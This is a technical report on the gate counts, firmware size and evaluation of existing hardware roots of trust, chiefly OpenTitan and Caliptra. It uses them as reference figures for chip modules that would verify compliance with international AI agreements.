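# Size of existing hardware roots of trust as reference figures for AI verification modules

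## What a root of trust does and how its size is measured

A root of trust is the hardware and first code in a computer that everything else must trust, because nothing beneath them can check them. It may be a separate security chip or a block inside a larger one. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its glossary entry *roots of trust* as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for such hardware, says in a definition quoted by PUFsecurity's *RoT* that a system has to trust this component "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

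Researchers have proposed using this kind of hardware to help verify international agreements on AI. If rival states agreed to limit how they train or deploy large AI models, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and some of it could come from the AI chips themselves. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list security features built into AI chips as one of six ways to get such evidence, and warn that many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attack. Here, a verification module is a chip or block that reports signed facts about an AI chip's use to a party that does not trust its maker.

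Any estimate of an AI verification module's size has to start from existing hardware. Four kinds are useful: OpenTitan, an open-source security chip; Caliptra, an open-source block that companies build into data-center chips; the discrete Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small separate chip on PC and server boards; and secure enclaves, which are protected processors or protected modes inside a main processor. The size of one of these is the base, and the size a new function adds is the increment.

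### Secure boot, keys and attestation

A chip starts by running code from read-only memory (ROM), which the factory wrote into the silicon. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes secure boot, in which this code checks a digital signature on the next piece of firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip itself. The check uses a public key stored in the ROM, in fuses or in memory that the factory can write only once. The firmware runs only if the signature is valid, meaning that the key's owner signed it. That firmware then checks the next piece, and so on up the chain.

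Measured boot records the firmware that runs but does not block any of it. Each stage computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next stage before starting it, and the chip keeps these hashes as measurements. Many designs then mix the measurements with a secret unique to the device to derive further keys, so altering the firmware changes those keys. In attestation, the chip signs its measurements with a derived key, and a remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

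*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) separates checks that a device enforces on itself, such as secure boot, from remote attestation, which reports the device's condition to an outsider. The difference matters a good deal between states. Secure boot lets a device run only software approved by whoever holds the signing key, normally the maker in the case of an AI chip. A foreign state gets little from it until it knows what the maker signed, which is why Baker and colleagues discuss how a verifier could revoke the designer's usual authority to sign updates.

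### Why a distrustful state wants a small module

Ordinary buyers of security hardware trust the company that designed it and worry about thieves, hackers and perhaps the factory. In AI verification, the designer, the factory and the chip's owner may all be working with a government that wants to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that hardware backdoors are not necessarily a concern in most security work but become highly relevant when the parties are this capable, and suggests that reaching mutual confidence in AI hardware might take years of collaboration.

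The inspecting state would need to establish that the manufactured chip matches the design it received and that the design contains no backdoor. Baker and colleagues describe a technique for checking the match, which the chip industry already uses to analyse failures and settle patent disputes. Technicians strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit from the pictures and compare it with the claimed one. This is slow because modern chips have up to 100 layers and features a few nanometers wide. Among other ways to speed it up, Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components, such as the security module, which saves more time the smaller the module is.

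Checking a design for backdoors requires reading it, so the relevant measure of size is the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software whose failure or subversion would break the security claim. *MicroHasTEE* (2026), a system for writing protected microcontroller firmware in Haskell, gives the usual reason for keeping this base small, which is that more code typically means more bugs. Some bugs are hard to spot, such as a flaw MacDonald and colleagues cite in Caliptra's firmware, which accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller had the privilege to issue them. The flaw caused no crash or memory corruption, so a reviewer could find it only by knowing which callers the design is supposed to trust. A deliberate backdoor could look the same, and if it were in the ROM or the circuit, no update could remove it from chips already in use.

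Even a tiny, flawless root of trust will sign false statements if the AI chip around it sends it false signals. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier must also confirm that the root of trust really connects to the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. The trusted computing base therefore includes the wires and sensors that feed the root of trust, but the published sizes of existing products do not include them.

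### Units for hardware and firmware

Engineers describe a digital circuit in text, usually at a level of detail called register-transfer level (RTL). A synthesis tool turns this text into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the connections between them. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits from a library for a specific manufacturing process. Layout software then places the cells and draws the wires.

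The simplest hardware measure is the number of cell instances in the netlist, but it is crude because an inverter and a much larger adder cell each count as one. The number of flip-flops, which store one bit each, measures how much data the circuit can hold in them and depends little on the manufacturing process. The chip's owner pays for silicon area, measured in square micrometers (µm²) or square millimeters, and the area of a given circuit shrinks with every new process generation.

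Gate equivalents (GE) remove most of that dependence. One GE is the area of a two-input NAND gate, the basic logic gate that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The conversion is

GE = area of the circuit's cells ÷ area of one NAND2 cell,

with both areas from the same library, and 1 kGE is a thousand gate equivalents.

The datasheet for *NAND2_X1*, a cell in Nangate's free 45-nanometer library, lists an area of 0.798 µm². A block whose cells cover 10,000 µm² in that library is therefore 10,000 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 12,530 GE, or about 12.5 kGE. A flip-flop in the same library, *DFF X1*, takes 4.522 µm², or 5.67 GE, so holding a 256-bit key in flip-flops takes about 1.45 kGE, not counting the logic that uses the key.

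The NAND2 cell in a 180-nanometer library from the contract chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries (2022) has an area of 10.976 µm². The same 12.5 kGE block would cover roughly 137,500 µm² in this library, nearly fourteen times as much silicon. The figure is approximate because other cells do not scale between the two libraries exactly as the NAND2 cell does.

Macros are ready-made blocks that the layout software places whole, such as memories, fuse arrays and the pads that connect a chip to the outside. Some reports convert macro area to GE too, but the resulting figure is a poor guide to inspection effort, because a memory repeats one tiny cell many thousands of times and an inspector can examine it as a pattern. The logic count covers only standard cells and is usually a better guide.

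Firmware size is usually measured in source lines of code (SLOC), excluding blank lines and comments. This count tracks how much work it takes a person to read the source. Image size, in kibibytes, measures the compiled program stored on the chip, including library code and fixed data. It tracks how much memory the firmware needs and how much an inspector must examine if the maker provides no source code. Whether the code is in ROM or mutable firmware also matters, because ROM is permanent, while a signed update can replace mutable firmware, which must then be checked again.

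### Why published sizes disagree

The largest gaps between size figures come from whether memories are counted. OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) lists the whole chip at about 4,100 kGE, of which only about 2,260 kGE is logic. Someone who quotes "the size of OpenTitan" without specifying which figure they mean can be off by a factor of almost two. The choice can also be hidden in the script that computes kGE. One script from lowRISC, a non-profit that develops open-source chip designs, multiplies the number of each type of cell by its area relative to a NAND2 gate and adds up the results. It skips any block whose name isn't in the cell library, and memory macros normally aren't.

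Options in the design and the choice of synthesis tool also move the number. lowRISC publishes the area of Ibex, its small 32-bit processor core, in four configurations, both for the free synthesis tool Yosys and as an estimate for commercial tools:

| Ibex configuration | Main features | Yosys (kGE) | Commercial, estimated (kGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| micro | reduced register set | 16.85 | about 15 |
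| small | three-cycle multiplier | 26.60 | about 24 |
| maxperf | one-cycle multiplier, extra pipeline stage | 32.48 | about 30 |
| maxperf-pmp-bmfull | adds memory protection and bit-manipulation instructions | 66.02 | about 61 |

The size figures differ by roughly a tenth between tools and by a factor of nearly four between configurations. The comparison between tools is only approximate. According to lowRISC, the Yosys figures assume registers built from latches instead of flip-flops, and the figures from commercial tools are rough estimates.

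Some sources don't give a size in GE. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* reports area in µm² on a manufacturing process that it describes only as "moderately advanced". Without the NAND2 area for that process, the figures can't be converted directly to GE, but the flip-flop count in the same table can be used to estimate it. The Caliptra figures also come from synthesis, before layout. Layout software adds buffers to drive the clock and long wires, and it leaves gaps between cells, so the finished block takes up more area than the synthesis figures.

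Countermeasures against physical attack make a root of trust larger. An attacker can disturb a chip with a voltage spike or laser pulse during a security check, so designers add redundancy. For example, MacDonald and colleagues describe how OpenTitan's firmware checks some values twice in a row and stores true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that one flipped bit cannot change one into the other. Designers may also duplicate hardware logic and require the outputs to agree. Synthesis tools tend to remove duplicate logic, so CHIPS Alliance requires companies that integrate Caliptra to confirm that the netlist still matches the RTL and that no countermeasure has been lost. A smaller gate count for the same design can therefore be a sign that countermeasures are missing.

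Line counts depend on what is included. *MicroHasTEE* reports 4,548 lines of its own code. The library modules that its compiler loads add another 13,258, though the compiler prunes unused parts before it generates code, and the count omits the C compiler, the linker and the standard C library. Any total from 4,500 to well over 17,000 lines is therefore defensible. Rust, the language of Caliptra's firmware, allows unit tests inside source files, so a tool that counts whole files counts the tests too. For OpenTitan's hardware, MacDonald and colleagues leave out verification code and automatically generated register files. Leaving out the tests makes sense for a measure of size, but the generated registers still become gates on the chip, and a suspicious state would have to check either the generated text or the generator.

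### Ways to evaluate a module

Common Criteria is an international scheme, standardized as ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating security products. The maker writes a document that sets out what the product protects and against whom, an accredited laboratory examines the product against it, and a national agency issues the certificate. The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, shows how much evidence the laboratory examined. Source code or circuit descriptions are required from EAL4 up, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5, shows how strong an attacker the product withstood in testing, judged by factors such as time, expertise and equipment. A high EAL alone does not mean a product is hard to break. More important for AI verification, the scheme is designed for makers who cooperate, so a foreign state can rely on a certificate only as far as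 it trusts the laboratory and the agency behind it.

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules. NIST and its Canadian counterpart administer it through accredited laboratories. Of its four levels, the lowest sets basic requirements with almost no physical protection, and the highest requires a module to detect and respond to attempts to open it. The tests cover areas such as correct implementation of approved algorithms, key handling and self-tests. They would not cover whether a module counted an AI chip's operations correctly.

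In an independent code review, people or tools outside the design team read the source. MacDonald and colleagues ran AI agents over 72,200 lines from Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, a firmware project for server boards. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, although that total can include the same bug from separate runs. With the better of two models, the agents found 17 of the 34 known bugs in a test set. When the researchers repeated one scan five times, 16 of 25 issues appeared in only one run. The maintainers agreed on about half of the 56 findings that more than one of them judged, which is no better than chance. A review that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that there are none, and even weaker evidence if the maker may have hidden something deliberately.

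Formal proof gives a stronger guarantee about a narrower claim. Engineers write a precise specification, and software checks a mathematical proof that the program or circuit meets it. Baker and colleagues cite seL4, a 2009 operating-system kernel with a proof of correct implementation, but they describe formal proof as labor-intensive and hard to apply to complex designs. They think it may be more practical for a verification system, because the system's job is narrow and could run on a hypervisor (the layer that separates virtual machines) of tens of thousands of lines, compared with millions in Linux. A proof covers only the design as written, so the state would still need to compare the silicon with the design, and the proof would not catch a mistake in the specification.

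### The functions a verification module would add

Existing roots of trust already handle boot, keys and signing, and the proposals for AI chips would add three functions. Compute accounting counts the work an AI chip performs, such as arithmetic operations, so that a verifier can compare the total with what the owner declared. Logging keeps a record of what the chip ran, in a form that exposes any later change. A location check times the chip's signed reply to a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

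## OpenTitan: a complete open-source security chip

OpenTitan is the easiest existing root of trust to measure, because the project publishes its design files, tests and block-by-block synthesis results. Google launched it in 2018 with lowRISC and other partners, according to OpenTitan's website, and announced it publicly in November 2019. lowRISC now maintains the design. Engineers froze the RTL of the project's stand-alone chip, Earl Grey, in June 2023 and sent an early release to the factory (tapeout) that November. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, began fabricating the production version in February 2025.

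Chromebooks containing the chip are now on sale, and Google expects to have it in its own data centers later in 2026 (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 4 March 2026). By Google's count, the first product took seven years of work. The partners cooperated throughout and did not have to satisfy a hostile inspector, so a verification module designed from scratch could easily take as long.

A second OpenTitan design, Darjeeling, is a block that a company can build into a larger chip, which is closer to what an AI chip would need. The project history lists a Darjeeling tapeout in October 2025, when the chip company Rivos announced that it had securely loaded the first keys and identity into a root of trust based on the design. The detailed gate counts below are for Earl Grey.

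### What the chip contains

Earl Grey's processor, lowRISC's Ibex core, runs all the firmware. The chip has a ROM for the first boot code, flash memory for firmware that the maker or owner can update, and SRAM for working data. Fuses hold device secrets and settings.

Four accelerators do most of the cryptography. AES encrypts data. HMAC computes hashes from the SHA-2 family, and KMAC computes hashes from the newer SHA-3 family. Both can also mix a secret key into the hash, so anyone with the key can check that nobody has altered a message. The fourth, OTBN (OpenTitan Big Number), is a small programmable processor that does arithmetic on the very large numbers used in digital signatures.

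These blocks need random numbers and keys. An entropy source collects physical noise, a generator called CSRNG turns it into random bits, and two distribution blocks deliver the bits around the chip. The key manager uses KMAC to derive keys and can pass them directly to the accelerators, so the firmware never has to handle them. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the design document for KMAC, describes similar private channels into KMAC for the ROM controller and for the life-cycle controller, which decides whether test and debug features work at each stage of the chip's life. A fault in KMAC could therefore affect several of the chip's main security functions.

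An alert handler collects alarms from the other blocks and can reset the chip in response. The rest of the chip is mostly ordinary hardware, including serial ports, a USB port, timers, buses, and the ring of pads around the edge.

### Area by block

OpenTitan's synthesis report for 2 May 2024 breaks the chip's total of about 4,100 kGE down by block. The largest blocks, and a few smaller ones that matter for security, are as follows:

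| Block | Logic (kGE) | Macros (kGE) | Total (kGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main SRAM and its controller | 17.4 | 724.3 | 741.7 |
| Pad ring | 1.0 | 549.9 | 550.8 |
| Fuses and their controller | 118.2 | 284.7 | 402.8 |
| OTBN | 308.0 | 63.2 | 371.2 |
| KMAC | 344.8 | 0 | 344.8 |
| Ibex processor | 192.4 | 69.8 | 262.2 |
| CSRNG | 119.6 | 0 | 119.6 |
| AES | 113.0 | 0 | 113.0 |
| Entropy source | 97.4 | 0 | 97.4 |
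| Flash controller | 91.5 | 0 | 91.5 |
| Key manager | 87.4 | 0 | 87.4 |
| Alert handler | 77.8 | 0 | 77.8 |
| HMAC | 67.0 | 0 | 67.0 |
| ROM and its controller | 16.7 | 48.1 | 64.8 |
| Whole chip | 2,261.5 | 1,838.3 | 4,099.8 |

The three largest items are mostly macros. Main memory, pads and fuses make up about 41% of the total area but only 6% of the logic. Adding up every block by function gives a better picture of what an inspector would have to read:

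| Function | Logic (kGE) | Share of logic | Macros (kGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography, entropy and key management | 1,180.0 | 52% | 63.2 |
| Ports, pins and other input and output | 362.7 | 16% | 619.8 |
| Controllers for SRAM, ROM, fuses and flash | 258.5 | 11% | 1,085.5 |
| Ibex, with its timer, interrupts and debug port | 232.5 | 10% | 69.8 |
| Clocks, power, reset and buses | 119.4 | 5% | 0 |
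| Alarms and life-cycle control | 108.5 | 5% | 0 |

The first row covers OTBN, KMAC, AES, HMAC, CSRNG, the entropy source, the two distribution blocks and the key manager. Together, these blocks generate, protect and use keys, and they have about six times as much logic as the processor that runs all the firmware. Any module that signs reports will need some of this cryptography, though probably not all of it.

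The total leaves out the flash memory. The flash controller has 91.5 kGE of logic and no macro, and no other row in the synthesis report could contain the flash array. The report's macro total of 1,838.3 kGE is exactly the sum of eight other macros: the main SRAM, the pads, the fuses, the memories in Ibex, OTBN and one serial port, the ROM, and a small SRAM that keeps its data while the chip sleeps. The analog circuits, such as clock sources and voltage sensors, are probably missing too, since their block shows only 17.7 kGE of logic. The real chip is therefore larger than 4,100 kGE.

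The omission affects inspection as well as cost. Each synthesis report gives version numbers for the public code on GitHub and for a separate "foundry" revision, which probably holds the parts specific to the factory's process, such as memories, pads and analog circuits. If so, an outsider can read the chip's logic but not necessarily the macros, which make up 45% of the counted area. Many of the macros are regular and easy to check by eye, but the analog sensors that detect tampering with the chip's voltage or clock are not.

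A security block inside an AI chip would not need everything in Earl Grey. The larger chip already has pads and ports, and the advanced manufacturing processes used for AI chips generally don't offer built-in flash. Subtracting the input and output group and the flash controller from the logic count leaves about 1,807 kGE. This rough estimate assumes that every other block stays the same size, and it leaves out the interface between the security block and the rest of the chip. It still suggests that moving an OpenTitan-style design inside an AI chip would cut the logic by only about a fifth, because most of the logic is in the cryptography and the controllers.

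### The processor and the cost of protecting it

Ibex accounts for 192.4 kGE of logic in Earl Grey, about three times the 66 kGE that lowRISC publishes for the largest configuration of the core alone. Much of the gap comes from countermeasures, as Earl Grey runs two copies of Ibex in lockstep and raises an alarm if their outputs differ. Two 66 kGE cores would take 132 kGE. The rest includes the control logic for the instruction cache, the checking logic and the connections to the chip's buses.

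Memory protection stops one piece of firmware from reading or overwriting memory that belongs to another. In a verification module, it could keep a fault in the external communication code from reaching the signing key. Without it, a reviewer would have to assume that any of the firmware could access all memory. In lowRISC's figures for the free Yosys tool, adding memory protection together with bit-manipulation instructions increases Ibex from 32.48 to 66.02 kGE, so memory protection alone adds less than about 33.5 kGE per core. At that upper limit, it would take up 67 kGE in a lockstep pair, about 3% of the chip's logic.

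### Why KMAC is so large

KMAC is the largest block of logic on the chip, at 344.8 kGE, mainly because it resists side-channel attacks. In these attacks, someone with physical access measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it works and deduces the key from small variations. KMAC resists them by masking, which splits each secret bit into two shares, one of them random, so that the bit is 1 if the shares differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who learns only one share learns nothing about the bit.

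Steps of the hash that only combine bits by exclusive-or are simple to mask, because the hardware can run them separately on each share with two copies of the circuit. The remaining step multiplies bits together, which requires the shares to interact. KMAC handles it with special multipliers that mix in a fresh random bit each time, so that no intermediate value reveals the secret. According to OpenTitan's design document, KMAC has 800 of these multipliers and runs each half of its 1,600-bit state through them in turn. One round of the hash then takes four clock cycles, and a full hash step of 24 rounds takes 96. Using 1,600 multipliers would be faster but would take more area.

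Masking also needs storage. The state takes 3,200 flip-flops because each of its 1,600 bits has two shares, and the multipliers need another 3,200 for intermediate values. At 5.67 GE per flip-flop, the ratio in Nangate's 45-nanometer library, these 6,400 flip-flops come to about 36 kGE, about half of the 73.6 kGE of registers in KMAC. This is approximate, since Earl Grey uses a different library and the document describes the current version of KMAC, which isn't exactly the one in the chip. According to the document, the masked round logic takes more than twice the area of an unmasked version.

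OpenTitan's *HMAC HWIP Technical Specification* says the HMAC block is not hardened against side channels or injected faults and is meant only to speed up hashing. The block takes 67.0 kGE, about a fifth of KMAC's area, though part of the difference comes from their different hash algorithms.

The comparison shows where the designer of a verification module could save area. The owner of an AI chip has physical access to it and may want to extract the signing key to forge reports, so any block that handles the key needs protection like KMAC's. A block that only hashes information the owner already knows can omit this protection, so logging could take less area. The current KMAC design has an option that removes the keyed functions, which requires designers to turn masking off as well.

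### How the figure moved in ten weeks

Synthesis reports from February to May 2024 show how much the size of one design can change while its purpose stays the same. Logic grew from 2,192.1 kGE on 22 February to a peak of 2,580.3 kGE in the report that OpenTitan published for 8 March, an increase of 18% in about two weeks. By 2 May it had fallen back to 2,261.5 kGE. The blocks that changed most, with OTBN for comparison, were these:

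| Logic (kGE) | 22 Feb | 29 Feb | 7 Mar | 18 Mar | 25 Mar | 2 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMAC | 189.0 | 475.7 | 474.6 | 344.6 | 347.5 | 344.8 |
| HMAC | 32.3 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 67.0 |
| Three I2C ports | 90.3 | 90.3 | 143.4 | 143.1 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| Four UART ports | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| OTBN | 302.3 | 314.6 | 311.4 | 314.1 | 308.7 | 308.0 |
| Whole chip | 2,192.1 | 2,488.5 | 2,540.6 | 2,389.0 | 2,261.7 | 2,261.5 |

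(I2C and UART are simple serial connections to other chips.)

Almost all of KMAC's growth came in a single day. KMAC measured 188.8 kGE in OpenTitan's synthesis report of 28 February and 475.7 kGE in the next day's report. Registers account for only 2 kGE of the increase, and the rest is combinational logic, meaning gates that compute but store nothing. Masking can't be the reason, because it would have added thousands of flip-flops.

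A more likely cause is the random number generator inside KMAC, which supplies the random bits that masking uses. Kim, in *[kmac] Entropy Generation submodule*, describes an early version that used shift registers to stretch its random input to 320 bits, then used each bit five times to fill 1,600. Shift registers are small, but their output follows simple linear rules that make it easier to predict. According to a comment in later OpenTitan source code, KMAC now uses a single unrolled Bivium, a small stream cipher. Unrolling repeats the cipher's logic so that it produces many bits in one clock cycle, which adds a lot of gates but few flip-flops. That matches the jump, but the link is an inference because the synthesis reports don't give reasons for changes in size.

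KMAC then shrank by 130 kGE between 7 and 18 March, again with almost no change in its registers. The engineers may have found a smaller way to build the same generator, but a change in the synthesis settings could also explain the drop.

HMAC's growth is easier to explain. An older OpenTitan specification describes a block that computed only SHA-256, with a 256-bit key and a 16-word buffer. The current block also computes SHA-384 and SHA-512, accepts keys of up to 1,024 bits and has a 32-word buffer. The longer key and buffer add 1,280 bits of storage, or about 7 kGE at the 45-nanometer ratio. SHA-512 also uses 64-bit words instead of SHA-256's 32-bit words, so much of the arithmetic has to double in width. Between 7 and 18 March, HMAC's registers grew from 16.2 to 34.3 kGE and its combinational logic from 16.4 to 39.3 kGE, as one would expect from such a change.

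Each of OpenTitan's three I2C ports took 50.7 kGE in the synthesis report of 21 March and 13.2 kGE four days later. Registers account for 32 kGE of each port's reduction, equivalent to roughly 5,600 flip-flops. That is a lot of storage to delete from a serial port, so the engineers may instead have moved the buffers into small memories. If so, the report doesn't count those memories, because its macro total stayed at 1,838.3 kGE, and part of the fall in the chip's logic between March and May is a change in what the report counts.

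The figures also contain some noise. OTBN's logic measured 302.3 kGE on 22 February, 319.6 kGE a day later in OpenTitan's results, and 302.7 kGE on 5 March in OpenTitan's report. This 6% rise and fall probably comes from the synthesis tool, which searches for a good circuit by trial and does not always find the same one. Differences of a few percent between two versions of a block therefore mean little.

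The figures for 2 May 2024 are the best guide to the finished chip but may not match it exactly. The project was still testing a release candidate dated 20 August 2024, and Nuvoton's production run began in February 2025.

### Firmware

At startup, Earl Grey's ROM code checks the signature on the ROM extension, a second piece of code stored in updatable flash. The ROM extension then checks the chip owner's firmware. A cryptographic library gives that firmware a standard way to use AES, KMAC, OTBN and the other accelerators.

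An inspector should count the ROM separately, since no update can fix it. A verification module may not need the whole library, because it would use only the routines for its own signatures and hashes. Leaving out masking in hardware can also add firmware. OpenTitan's HMAC block is unhardened, for example, and the project advises users who need protection to use KMAC or a software implementation.

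According to Google, OpenTitan's repository has grown from 2,500 commits at its public launch to more than 29,200, but those commits cover the hardware and its tests as well as the firmware. When production samples became available in February 2025, Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) said that reference firmware for provisioning and applications was still to come.

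Two firmware features matter for a verification module. The first is that Earl Grey's secure boot supports SLH-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. This matters because the ROM may have to stay trustworthy for many years, and a future attacker who could break the older schemes could sign false firmware. The second is ownership transfer, which lets a new owner control firmware updates without the previous party's co-signature. Google presents this as a benefit to buyers, but in an AI agreement it could be a loophole, because an operator who became the chip's owner could install firmware that reports whatever the operator likes. The attestation would have to identify the module's owner, or the design would have to fix the owner permanently.

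### Testing and outside review

OpenTitan's engineers take each block through verification stages. V1 covers basic functions, V2 the full set of features, V2S the security countermeasures and V3 the remaining gaps. Google says the blocks and the whole Earl Grey design have functional and code coverage above 90%, with more than 40,000 tests running every night. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that the tests exercise, and functional coverage is the share of planned situations that they produce.

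A high overall coverage score can hide weak spots. In OpenTitan's report for the August 2024 release candidate, 880 of 890 test runs on KMAC passed, and the coverage score was 94.28. That score is the plain average of seven percentages, six of which lie between 92% and 100%. The seventh, which measures how thoroughly the tests explored the block's state machines, is only 77.46%. State machines control the order in which a circuit does things, so a rare sequence of events could cause trouble there. At stage V3, only 3 of 10 runs passed. Several of the failures came from a stress test that resets the block at random moments, after which an error code did not match the expected value. The fault could lie in the test rather than the circuit, and the engineers had time to fix it before production.

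High test coverage also does not rule out a backdoor planted by a dishonest designer. Random tests would almost never trigger a backdoor that opens only for one secret 128-bit input, even if they exercised every line of code around it.

The project brought in Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute for applied cybersecurity, to test the chip against physical attacks. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes the tests, which used engineering samples and production chips. The team etched and milled away the packaging to expose the silicon, then located the security-critical parts by the faint light that working transistors emit. They tried to extract keys from side-channel measurements, and fired lasers and electromagnetic pulses at the chip to make it skip or corrupt operations. They tested OTBN, the memories, Ibex and the cryptographic accelerators, and assumed a very strong attacker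 with physical access to the chip.

The laboratory site's EAL7 Common Criteria certificate covers the site and its procedures, and does not give Earl Grey an EAL7 rating. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says that the evaluation led to "several hardening measures" and that the institute's future work should help OpenTitan's designs reach the highest assurance levels. Neither account describes individual weaknesses, so an outside reader can't tell how serious they were.

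The 64 confirmed findings from the code scan by MacDonald and colleagues cover Caliptra and OpenPRoT as well as OpenTitan, so they don't give a bug count for OpenTitan alone either.

A foreign state could repeat much of Fraunhofer AISEC's work, because OpenTitan publishes its catalog of side-channel and fault-injection tests along with the tools. The tests would show how well a chip protects its key from a thief, but they were not designed to find backdoors or to check the silicon against the published design. The macros may not have a published design to check against.

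## Caliptra: a block built into larger chips

Caliptra is a block that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip, and it relies on that host chip for much of what Earl Grey, a complete chip with its own fuses and pads, does for itself. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains the design, aims it at data-center processors such as CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) and lists its functions as identity, measured boot and attestation. A verification module would sit in the same place and need the same functions, so Caliptra is probably the closest existing base for one.

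Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022, according to the Microsoft engineering blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to use the published circuit design and firmware without modification. A state that reviewed one release could reuse most of that work for every chip containing it. The state would still have to check each chip's silicon and everything the host chip connects to the block.

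### How version 1 starts up

When the power is stable, a small state machine in Caliptra signals that Caliptra is ready for fuse values. The host chip writes the values into Caliptra's registers and sets a bit that locks them until the next power cycle. Caliptra then starts its processor, a 32-bit core called VeeR EL2, which runs the ROM code.

One of the fuse values is a seed for the secret that makes each chip unique. CHIPS Alliance lists it among the inputs that the ROM uses to derive the chip's identity and keys, along with a hash of the manufacturer's public keys and a bit that turns off the check on the firmware's security version. A verifier would want to know how that bit is set, because with the check off, an operator could load an old, properly signed release that has known flaws.

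The host then writes Caliptra's firmware into the mailbox, a 128 KiB buffer. The ROM checks the firmware's signature and starts the first mutable code, which loads the runtime firmware. From then on, the runtime answers the host's requests. CHIPS Alliance requires the host to measure the code and configuration it boots and send the measurements to Caliptra, which stores them and reports them in signed attestations.

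Version 1 of Caliptra cannot start a transfer on the host's bus, so it can't read the host's memory to check a measurement. It signs whatever the host sends, so a dishonest host gets a genuine signature on a false report.

### What version 1 leaves to the host chip

CHIPS Alliance's integration documents for version 1 list the host's duties at length. The main ones, with what depends on each, are:

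| The host chip supplies | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Fuse values | The chip's identity, and whose firmware Caliptra accepts |
| Caliptra's firmware, at every cold start | Which signed release runs |
| SRAM for the processor and mailbox | The integrity of the running code and its data |
| Physical noise or finished random numbers | The unpredictability of random values |
| A key that unscrambles the device secret | The secrecy of the chip's identity keys |
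| Power, clock, reset and debug signals | When Caliptra restarts or clears its secrets |
| Measurements of the host's own code | The truth of the attestation |

The only evidence that many of these duties have been met is the chipmaker's word. For example, CHIPS Alliance requires that the device secret come directly from fuses, with no debug path that could inject another value, and asks for a "statement of conformance" as proof. An ordinary buyer may accept that, but a foreign state would have to inspect the wiring.

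The seed for the device secret is stored scrambled in fuses, and the host supplies the 256-bit key that unscrambles it. Some chipmakers may generate this key from physical variations in each chip, and others will wire it into the design shortly before production. CHIPS Alliance says the seed's confidentiality relies on this scrambling, and advises chipmakers to adopt policies against leaking seeds or programming the same seed into several devices.

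Under an AI agreement, a chipmaker might deliberately give two chips the same seed. The chips would then have the same factory identity, so an operator could declare one and hide the other. The chipmaker might also deliberately keep a chip's seed and unscrambling key, which would let it derive the identity keys and impersonate the chip. Scanning the Caliptra block under a microscope would reveal neither practice.

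Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review Caliptra. The resulting report, *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), identifies a related weakness in how Caliptra gets its firmware. A controller in the host has to load the firmware, but Caliptra cannot verifiably measure that controller's own code. The reviewers concluded that the controller is the real root of the measurements, and urged the project to let Caliptra load its firmware from flash itself.

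Caliptra's published area covers only part of the trusted computing base. It leaves out the fuses, the circuit that reads them, the noise source and the host code that runs first. In OpenTitan, the fuse controller alone takes 118 kGE of logic. Version 1 of Caliptra also has no non-volatile storage of its own, which matters for any function that has to keep a log.

### Growth from version 1.0 to version 2.1

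CHIPS Alliance publishes synthesis results for the Caliptra core together with its memories. Microsoft's blog post gives a gate count for the 2.1 subsystem, which wraps more hardware around the core:

| Version | Date | Standard cells (µm²) | Memory (µm²) | Total (µm²) | Other count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 core | October 2023 | 89,279 | 239,937 | 337,088 | 45,601 flip-flops |
| 1.1 core | June 2024 | 93,916 | 239,937 | 341,725 | 164,505 flip-flops |
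| 2.0 core, without ROM | April 2025 | 172,012 | 319,147 | 491,159 | 1,559,238 cell instances |
| 2.1 subsystem | October 2025 | not given | not given | not given | 1,640,145 gates |

The Caliptra core takes up about 0.34 mm² in version 1.1 and 0.49 mm² in version 2.0. Both are less than a thousandth of an 800 mm² die, which is roughly the size of a large AI chip. The version 2.0 figure for standard cells is the total area minus the memory, and its date refers to the manufacturing process.

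The area outside memory grew to about 1.8 times its size between versions 1.1 and 2.0, from 93,916 to 172,012 µm². In the 1.1 results, standard cells and memory add up to 7,872 µm² less than the total. The missing area is probably the ROM, because the 1.0 results list exactly 7,872 µm² as macro area and the 1.0 and 1.1 results both include the ROM. If it is something else that the 2.0 figure also includes, the area grew to about 1.7 times its size.

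For Caliptra 2.0, CHIPS Alliance lists 59,934 µm² of combinational area, 430,763 µm² of sequential area and 319,147 µm² of memory. The first two add up to within 462 µm² of the total, so the sequential figure must already include the memory. Subtracting the memory leaves about 111,600 µm² for flip-flops and similar cells, or 65% of the logic area.

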